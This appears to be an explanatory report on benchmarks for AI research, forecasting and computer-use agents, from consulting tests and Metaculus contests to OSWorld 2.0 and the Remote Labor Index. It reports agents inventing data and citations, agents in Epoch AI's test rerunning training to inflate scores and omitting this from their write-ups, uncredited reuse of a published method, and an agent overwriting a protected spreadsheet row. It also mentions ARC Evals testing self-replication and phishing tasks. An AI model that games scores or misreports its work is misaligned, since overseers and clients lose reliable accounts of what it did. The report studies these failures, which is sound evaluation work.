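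Each task comes with two to four files, such as spreadsheets and PDFs, so the test depends less on web research than LifeSearch does. The files contain deliberate traps. Two tables may use different units, a footnote may contradict the main text, or a simple average may give a plausible but wrong answer where the task needs a weighted one. In one task, a packaging company is deciding on a freight programme, and one wrong revenue figure would mean basing about €4.5 billion of investment on an error.

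Each report gets two kinds of marks. About 15 yes-or-no checks test for specific results. A former consultant also gives it between 0 and 3 points on each of five criteria: accurate data, sound reasoning, relevance, correct execution of the requested operations, and format. If $V$ is the percentage of checks passed and $\bar{r}$ is the average of the five marks, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{V}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{100\,\bar{r}}{3}$$

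A report that gets a zero on any criterion scores zero overall. To be *acceptable*, a report must have no zeros, pass at least 80% of the checks and get an average mark of at least 2.5. Since marks are whole numbers, that average requires at least 13 of the 15 available points. A report with 12 points that passes 80% of the checks scores 80 out of 100 but is not acceptable.

| | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
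|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Average share of checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Reports with a zero on any criterion, of 70 | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Acceptable reports, of 70 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

o3's average score was 23 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, a gap too large to put down to chance, but it produced only two more acceptable reports out of 70, which could easily be chance. The averages differ mainly because of how often each agent failed badly. Without the reports that scored zero, the averages are about 75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68 for o3 and 66 for Claude Opus 4.6, which reverses the order at the top. Avoiding very bad reports raises an agent's average, but a client who needs a finished report may care more about the last row.

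The models also failed in different ways. Seven of o3's reports must have got zero on every criterion, because only seven had any zeros and there were seven zeros on each criterion. Asthana and colleagues instead describe o3 as failing in proportion, because its zeros are spread evenly across the criteria. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's bad reports had some good parts. The consultants' comments suggest that it hadn't read the supplied files in 27 of its 70 attempts, so some of its low score may reflect how it was connected to the files more than its ability to analyse them.

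For 45 of the tasks, none of the three agents produced an acceptable report. At least one agent did for the remaining 25, but a firm using all three would have needed someone to read all three reports on each task to find the acceptable ones.

The best averages on LifeSearch and the consulting test, 63.4 and 61.4, are close by coincidence. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between such tests must account for differences in settings, model versions and definitions of the score, and these two tests differ in all three. LifeSearch has no threshold for an acceptable report, so the consulting test's acceptance rate can't be applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models would probably get more than 16% of their consulting reports accepted, but the average score they would need is hard to guess because a report must do well on nearly everything.

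### Three faults a reader can look for

A model sorted the consultants' written comments by type of fault. These are the numbers of reports, out of 70 for each agent, in which it found the faults most relevant to research:

| Fault | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a trap in the files | 10 | 13 | 24 |
| Invented data | 17 | 16 | 48 |
| False citation | 11 | 5 | 7 |
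| Irrelevant material | 10 | 21 | 28 |

The counts are rough. A simple keyword program often sorted the same comments differently from the model, and the counts leave out any fault the consultant didn't mention. They also describe agents from early 2026 or before.

One trap is a conflict between sources, which is easy to miss because a report that ignores it reads more smoothly than one that explains it. Suppose the manager commissions a report on cold storage in her region. A trade association says that capacity grew by 6% last year, while official statistics show a fall of 1%. The association may count only warehouses that rent out space, while the official figures may also include those that manufacturers run for themselves. An agent that finds the association's page first may write that the market is growing without mentioning the official figures.

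To find such a conflict, the manager should look for another source for each of the two or three figures on which the conclusion depends. If the sources disagree, the report should mention the disagreement and give the reason for choosing one over the other. She should also check that the conflict is real. *DRNOISE* counts two statements as contradictory only if they concern the same thing, period and conditions, and many apparent conflicts don't meet that standard.

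DRNOISE also has a good method for measuring this fault. Each question appears in two versions with the same truthful documents, but one version adds a summary that states a false value. Apart from chance, any difference between an agent's results on the two versions should come from the false summary. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) requires agents to reconcile sources in every task. LifeSearch includes conflicts in some tasks, but its main results don't separate those tasks, so they don't show how often agents such as GPT-5.6 Sol miss the conflicts. The consulting test found missed traps in 47 of 210 reports, but that count combines conflicts with arithmetical traps and covers only the older agents.

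Unsupported citations are easier to check, because the reader can open the cited source. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, uses a model to label each citation as supported, partly supported, contradicted, or impossible to judge from the available material. A citation is partly supported if the source backs only part of the claim. For example, a report might say that a company opened a cold store in 2025 and thereby cut its energy use by 20%, while the cited press release mentions only the opening. The method also checks separately whether the claim is true, since other sources may confirm the 20% cut.

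A citation can link to a real page that doesn't support the claim. In one consulting task about delivery riders in India, Claude Opus 4.6 cited a Chinese data sheet for an electronic component and two programming questions about spreadsheet files, all of them real pages. To check a citation, the reader has to open the page, find the passage and compare it with every part of the sentence that cites it, including the date and the unit. For a long report, she could do this for the most important claims and a few others chosen at random.

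This fault has the most recent measurements of the three. On WANDR, 57.5% of the excerpts that Perplexity's 2026 system submitted didn't support the full claim, and 41.4% of its pages failed to meet a substantive requirement. The system usually found a relevant page but claimed more than the page supported. WANDR's rules are demanding and its records are short list entries, so these figures aren't error rates for citations in ordinary reports. Claude Fable 5.2's relaxed score doesn't measure how often a citation falls short. LifeSearch doesn't measure this either, because its grader doesn't open the cited pages.

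The third fault is drift, in which the agent answers a question close to the one it was asked. The manager asks which manufacturers will need new refrigeration within two years, and the agent returns ten well-sourced pages on trends in the refrigeration industry. An agent can also drift by using figures from the wrong date. Wang and colleagues found that some agents, notably Hy4 Preview, used current figures when the task had set an earlier cut-off, so the figures were accurate when found but too recent for the question.

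The consultants noted irrelevant material in 59 of the 210 reports, but it was seldom the reason a report failed. All three agents got their highest average mark for relevance and their lowest for correct execution, which includes the calculations. In mid-2026 models, the fault has been described but not counted.

A reader can check whether a report has drifted from her question without opening its sources. Before reading, she lists each part of her question, including the place, the period and the decision she has to make. She then marks the sentence that answers each part. The report has omitted any part she can't match to a sentence, and a page with no marks probably answers a different question.

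## Questions whose answer is not yet known

The sales manager could turn her question about cold stores into a forecast by asking how likely a particular manufacturer is to announce a new one before 30 June. The event hasn't happened yet when the agent searches, so no web page can contain the answer. Nobody has to write a reference answer or a rubric either, because the forecast can later be checked against what happened.

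An agent can still copy other people's opinions, such as the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on events. A bot can also gain an advantage by merely expecting things to stay as they are, as in one 2026 contest where two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions ended in No. A good forecasting score is evidence that an agent can gather and weigh facts, but it doesn't separately measure how well the agent gathers them.

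### A fixed workflow from 2024

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, described a system that came close to the combined forecasts of people on five forecasting sites. One question was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023, and the rules specified that it had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power. The system took the same steps for every question:

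1. A model writes search queries, some about the question itself and some about sub-questions. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the economy as well as polls.
2. The program sends the queries to two news services.
3. GPT-3.5 reads the title and first 250 words of each article and rates its relevance. The program discards articles with low ratings.
4. GPT-3.5 summarises the remaining articles.
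5. Models read the best summaries, reason in writing and give probabilities. The program combines these in a trimmed mean, an average that limits the effect of extreme values.

Because its steps are fixed, the system can't follow up on what it reads. For example, after reading that a frozen valve had stopped an earlier Starship launch attempt, it couldn't search for news of a repair.

Halawi and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On 914 questions, the system averaged 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149. The best model without news scored 0.208, so the system closed about half the gap between that model and the crowd.

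These questions had already been decided by the time of the test, so the researchers had to simulate the past by showing the system only articles from before a chosen date. The choice of date can also give away the answer. The Starship question could close early only if the rocket flew, so counting back from the day it closed would have hinted at Yes. The researchers counted back from the planned closing date instead, a precaution that isn't needed in a live contest.

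### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run live contests between bots and people since 2024. Its report on the spring 2026 season, *FutureEval Spring Results*, covers 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, answered 99 of the questions. The bot team was the ten bots that did best on the other questions. If Metaculus had chosen them by their results on the same 99 questions, it might have picked bots that were merely lucky.

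The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

If a question ends in Yes, the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to Yes. If the question ends in No, the probabilities of No take their place. Suppose the bots say 60% and the professionals 66%. The bots score −9.5 if the answer is Yes and +16.3 if it is No. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

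*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score for each season. The last column converts each score into a probability. It shows the probability a bot team with that score would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
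| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The implied margin of error is roughly six points either way, so one team could still be moderately better. The teams' forecasts also differed. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

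The tie applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and bots, with about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September. No AI had won before. Both contests suggest that the best bots and the best people are now close in skill, but the team comparison is better evidence because, with fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, winning the Cup takes luck as well as skill.

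The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 about superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. But the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts, and adds that models can copy market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Metaculus avoids that problem because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same week, though both could still look up market odds.

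### How the leading bots search

Metaculus enters its own simple bots as a baseline. Each one searches for news, then gives a model a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt asks how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be No or Yes. It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. The bot makes five forecasts this way and combines them.

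This is still a fixed workflow, simpler than the 2024 one but with a much better model. A bot of this kind won the contest among bots in early 2025. In later contests, the best such bot placed 2nd of 96, 14th of 134 and, in spring 2026, 18th of 173, as other builders found better ways to use the models.

GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, runs several research processes at once, according to its builder, including a news service, Perplexity's deep-research model and GPT-5 with web search. Another process takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question and has a model read them. The program then collects forecasts from models, combines several runs and checks that the result follows the site's rules. The builder therefore fixed the workflow, including which services to consult, when to forecast and how to combine the results, while the research agents within it chose their own searches.

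Some evidence suggests that this extra research helps. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that prize-winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for other bots. Agents that searched repeatedly also tended to beat those that used a single round of retrieval. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, estimates that a good harness helps about as much as nine months of progress in models. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of search, though, because better builders probably make better choices in the rest of their bots' design too. When Metaculus compared bot makers' survey answers with their spring results, none of the 33 features it tested had a statistically significant effect.

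A more controlled test gave less encouraging results. Metaculus ran eleven bots on the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. One did no research, and even the bot that used AskNews, Metaculus's usual news service, didn't clearly beat it. DeepSeek-R1 is an old model and may have made poor use of what it found. But forecasting scores are also an imprecise measure of search, since even a few hundred questions may be too few to tell whether it helped. More reasoning had a clearer effect. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, the one with the higher setting scored better.

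### Inventing a training method

Research questions can also have answers that nobody knows yet, but they require an agent to produce a finding, not just a probability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a language model training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper on that method, each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

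Epoch AI reported how much of the human method's improvement over a strong existing baseline each agent achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the baseline. If the baseline scored 60 and the human method 70, that would be a score of 61.5. GPT-5.6 Sol gets 35% on a more generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and part of the improvement fell outside the rules. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

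Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better because scores vary by chance. Suppose a method's true score is 60 and runs typically vary by about one point. The best of ten runs will average about 61.5, the same apparent gain as in the example above. The agents' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new, so a manager who read only the agents' reports would have thought the project had gone much better than it had.

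Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, which it didn't credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several poor results. Neither fully matched the human score, so the agents had trouble making the method work even when they had the idea.

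The test covered only one invention, and the agents might have done better with another. The result for Claude Fable 5 may understate what the model could do, because Anthropic limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with no score to improve. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model expects, for a type of model that works on tables.

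For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credit and full access to the web. It ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. The original authors then graded each paper as they would a conference submission. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the one on tables 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

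Apart from a fault in the harness, which the researchers had to fix, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers also extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. The agents' engineering was a surprise, because nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

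The agents were much weaker at choosing what to pursue. The one working on tables rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

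More feedback didn't help. A separate reviewing agent read the drafts over 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a better, real-world dataset but spent its whole budget in just over two days, most of it before running a large experiment. It still made no new contribution. This result makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it comes from only one run.

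None of these agents hid or distorted its experiments to improve its conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a negative result here, although it had left its reruns out of its write-up for Epoch AI. This may be because Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a number, while these agents could report in a paper that an idea had failed. Honest reporting on one project is therefore weak evidence that the same model will report honestly on another.

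Two rejections are too few to show how often agents would fail on other research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches, which might have made them harsher. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, although it published the reviews and recruited collaborators with other views. The scores were so low that bias probably didn't change the verdicts.

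### Checking claims against findings

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more projects. Its test, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. The agent is given what scientists knew before the paper and what still puzzled them, but not the paper's method or findings. In 70 of the tasks, the agent has no number by which to measure its progress. Eight combinations of model and harness each tried every task once, for 800 runs in total.

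Experts read complete records of some runs and listed 45 failure patterns. For example, an agent may claim a result that its code doesn't produce, or describe a method it never ran. Fei and colleagues conclude that the patterns share an underlying weakness: agents don't reliably check what they wrote against what they found, or revise it when the two disagree.

These faults are hard to see in a finished report. A model that read only the record of the agent's actions found 64% of the failures in 50 runs that experts had labelled. A judging agent that could also open the code, data and logs found 81%. The manager would therefore learn more by asking for an agent's data and calculations than by asking for a longer explanation.

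Fei and colleagues attribute the weakness to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the test can't separate the model's effect from the harness's well. The list of patterns also doesn't show how often the agents failed, and some of the models, such as GPT-5-mini, were far from the strongest available.

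### What people decided in advance

Forecasting bots now do about as well as professionals, while research agents have failed even with far more time and money. The tasks differ in how much people settled before the agent started:

| | Forecasting contest | Inventing a method | Writing a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supplied | The question, deadline and rules for settling it | A goal, a baseline and a score to improve | A research question and a review form |
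| What the agent had to decide | Which facts matter and how likely the outcome is | Which idea to try and how to make it work | What to test, on what data, and whether the result matters |
| What decided success | Events | Measured gain, after people checked the work | The original authors' judgment |
| Sample | 99 shared questions in spring 2026 | One human method, two models new to it | Two questions, one of them repeated |

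Whoever wrote the Starship question had already decided for the forecaster that the launch was worth asking about, what counted as liftoff and when to stop waiting. Published facts may also be enough for a bot to forecast well without discovering anything new. An agent working on an open research question, by contrast, has to notice that six failed tests on artificial data don't settle it.

Agents do much better at research when they can measure progress. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a contest to train a small language model faster, and Kirgis and colleagues cite the company's work as a case of agents beating human experts. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that models have also solved important open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof. A clear measure lets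 an agent find out that an attempt was bad without judging the research for itself, but it isn't always enough, since Epoch AI's agents had one and still failed.

Reliable engineering is valuable in its own right, though it may not speed up a whole project by much. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, makes this point with Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If engineering takes half the time on a project and agents make it a hundred times faster, the project takes

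$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{100} = 0.505$$

of its former time, so it is only about twice as fast.

Both kinds of evidence may soon be out of date. After four contests with no clear improvement, the bots' deficit against professionals fell from 20 points to about one between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Neither Epoch AI's test nor the one by Kirgis and colleagues includes Claude Fable 5.2, and nobody has repeated the unpublished-paper test on the models that followed GPT-5.6 Sol.

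The manager could reasonably ask a leading bot how likely a named company is to announce a cold store by 30 June. If she asked why manufacturers in her region are putting off new cold stores, an agent would have to choose which explanations to test and recognise when it had too little evidence. She could break that question into dated forecasts, but choosing forecasts that would distinguish between the explanations is a large part of the research.

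## Acting in software and finishing paid projects

If a bot tells the sales manager that a company will probably announce a cold store by 30 June, someone still has to update the customer database, put a visit in the calendar and write to the company. Agents can now do this kind of work too, in the same programs office workers use.

### Screens, code and programming interfaces

An agent that works by screen receives a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click, and the harness performs it and sends back a new screenshot. This works with almost any program a person can use, but it is slow, and the screenshot may be out of date by the time the click arrives. In one task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of long desktop tasks, a pop-up drifts across a travel-booking site. Agents correctly locate the button that closes it but miss because the pop-up moves before the click arrives.

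An agent can also write code that changes files directly. A script can edit a thousand rows in a second, but it may break rules that the program would have enforced. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the raw contents of a workbook and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows. Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on the program's visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed one of the approvals.

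A *programming interface*, or API, lets one program send another a structured request, for example to create a customer record with a name and a phone number. An agent that uses an API doesn't have to click buttons on a screen, so it can't miss them. But it can only make the requests that the developers allowed for, and someone has to give it access.

Most agents mix these methods. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the screen.

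### When an action can't be undone

An agent that searches the web or edits a copy of a workbook can go back and correct its mistakes. Checking an email or a payment after it has been sent may reveal an error but won't undo it, so the agent has to recognise such actions and check them beforehand.

Suppose the manager lets an agent write to all 50 companies, and each message has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake. The errors add up as they did in her table. If they are independent, the chance that all 50 messages are free of serious mistakes is about 36%. She could correct the one or two bad entries in her table the next morning, but after a bad message she would have to apologise to a customer. As an easy precaution, she could let the agent write only drafts, which she sends herself. OpenAI describes a looser arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model fills in routine gaps on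 its own but waits for the user's answer on consequential decisions. That saves her time if the model can tell which decisions are consequential.

Test designers usually make every action reversible. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own copies of 31 websites, including a bank and an email service, so an agent that submits a false expense claim harms nobody. This makes the test safe to repeat, but the only consequence of a mistake is a lower score.

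### ACT-1 and the twelve tasks of 2023

In September 2022 the start-up Adept showed videos of ACT-1, a model that operated a web browser through an extension. A user typed a request in ordinary English, such as finding a house in Houston within a budget, and the model clicked, typed and scrolled through a property site. In another video it logged a sales call in Salesforce, a customer database, a task that would have taken a person many clicks. The videos showed that a model could turn a sentence into a series of actions in software built for people. But Adept chose the examples and didn't publish a success rate with them, so they had the same weakness as Katsen's spreadsheet of US states.

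A year later, researchers at ARC Evals (now METR) ran a more systematic test of whether an agent could gain resources and copy itself without help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), they connected language models to tools in four ways and gave the resulting agents twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones.

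### Long tasks on a desktop

Half of the 369 tasks in the first OSWorld take a person about two minutes or less. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a checked version of the benchmark. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours.

In one of them, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's rules, then collects receipts from an email account and matches them to charges on a bank statement. An old report contains the employee details that the form requires. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. Some of the evidence is also inconsistent, so the agent has to ask the user about it. A model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts. The researchers score the state of the system at the end, so the agent can do the steps in any workable order.

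At launch in June 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. Its attempts cost about $72 each on average, or roughly $350 per fully completed task. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% on the strict measure at about $25 an attempt, or $196 per completed task. A client who wanted only finished work would have got more of it per dollar from GPT-5.5, provided someone could tell which attempts had succeeded.

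Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard, often because they required quick reactions or skill at interpreting images and video.

The agents could generally click buttons and write code, but they failed because they lost track of instructions, overlooked messages that arrived midway or submitted work without checking it. In the expense task, agents read the rules and compared the bank charges, but still submitted claims with wrong fields or missing documents. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors. In a visa task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence.

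### Why 77.9% and 89.3% are not one rising line

Scores rose quickly after June. CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from a company that sells access to models, lists a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7% for that model on OSWorld 2.0. By the same calculation as for the financial models in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 didn't complete must have averaged about 62%, so a typical failure was well over half done. Anthropic reports a partial score of 89.3% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, but on a different version of the test, OSWorld 2.1. The table below shows how far a partial score can move while the model stays the same:

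| Model | 2.0, CometAPI's figures | 2.0, offline set, OpenAI's table | 2.1, offline set, Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | – | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 89.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores 5.6 points higher in the last column than in the first. So about half of the apparent gain from 77.9% to 89.3% comes with the change of test, and the other 5.8 points are the difference between the two models on the same version.

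The columns differ in several ways. The *offline set* leaves out tasks that need the internet and, according to *RSIAgent*, has 82 of the 108 tasks in the August release of OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic also used modified tasks and grading for the scores in Claude Fable 5.1's system card, according to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement. CometAPI's figures probably come from that card or the accompanying launch. The test's own researchers got the 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 by rerunning the model under the official settings.

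The harness can differ too. Most of the official runs rely on clicks and keystrokes, whereas the system described in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets the model run commands on the same machine. That system uses one model to do the work, simulate the user and judge the parts of the score that a program can't check. The official runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simulate the user and judge those parts.

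Anthropic's table doesn't give a strict score for Claude Fable 5.2, and it can't be calculated from the partial score. About 72% of tasks were complete if the unfinished ones averaged 62%, as they did for Claude Fable 5.1, but only about 47% were complete if the unfinished ones averaged 80%.

### Business workflows

AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, tests agents on routine office processes that run across several applications, such as moving a sales enquiry from an email into a customer database. The agent works through programming interfaces, so it does not have to read a screen, but it still has to find the right records and follow company rules.

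In Anthropic's November table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 53.9%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 42.5% and GPT-6 Astra 41.4%. The gap between the top two is small, given that published scores for the same model on this test can differ by more than a point. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has 18.1% in OpenAI's table and 19.6% in CometAPI's. The rise over a few months is much larger, with scores roughly tripling over two model updates, from about 17% for Claude Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 51.4% for Fable 5.2.

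APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, covers the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Professionals wrote its 480 tasks, in which an agent must find what it needs among the files and applications of a realistic project. When Mercor introduced the test in January 2026, the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24% of first attempts. Every model in the table above came out after that result.

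Agents' Last Exam is broader still, with more than a thousand tasks from experts in 55 professional fields. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5%. Graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of the public tasks, so an agent can score well mostly by working with files and code.

### Freelance projects with a client's brief

These tests all use tasks written or adapted for testing, but for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with work that people had already been paid to do. They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past projects, then added some from elsewhere. After discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects, including animations, product designs, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.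 A few had taken more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the freelancer's finished version. The agent gets the brief, the files, and a list of file formats that the judges can open. It must then return the finished product.

People judge the results because Mazeika and colleagues found that automated graders could not check an animation or a building plan. They had also tried detailed rubrics, but a design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish. Three judges each compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The *automation rate*, a strict score, is the share of projects in which most of the judges say that the agent's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

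In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. These are the later results from Anthropic's table, with the number of projects that each percentage implies:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

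The scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by a single project. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 20 points, a gap far too large to be luck, and it ran at high effort while the other models ran at the highest effort available to them.

Claude Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's automation rate, though it gained only about six points on OSWorld 2.1 and five on AA-Briefcase, a rubric-based test of knowledge work. One explanation is that the index counts only projects judged acceptable. If many of Claude Fable 5.1's projects fell just short, a modest improvement would have made many of them acceptable at once. The next rise could be smaller if the remaining projects are much further from acceptable.

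Anthropic's table doesn't show who ran these agents or who judged their work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind the index, keep 230 of the projects private, so Anthropic would have needed their cooperation to test on the whole set. Keeping the projects private makes it harder for a company to train on the answers, but it doesn't show whose judges decided that 99 projects were good enough. For a result this important, a buyer should want the judges' names and comments.

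### Which projects succeed

The few successes in 2025 were mostly creative work with sound and images, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and designing an advertisement or logo. Agents also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts.

Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing or malformed parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. Many of the failed projects required the agent to look at its own work or try it out, as a game developer does by playing the game.

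These findings describe agents that succeeded on at most six projects, and Anthropic doesn't break down its 41.3% by type of work. Claude Fable 5.2's 99 successes must include much more than a few sound effects and logos, but it is still unclear whether the model can draw a floor plan that matches the client's sketch.

The automation rate also gives a $30 logo the same weight as a $10,000 animation. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but they were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. The November table doesn't list the dollar value of completed projects, so the 41.3% completed could account for more or less than 41.3% of the money.

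### What the brief and the judges supply

The projects in the index are already specified, whereas a freelancer often has to help a client work out what a vague request means. The person who did each job supplied the brief and the files, and Mazeika and colleagues followed up when something was missing, so the agent can rely on having everything it needs. They excluded projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, projects that require a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

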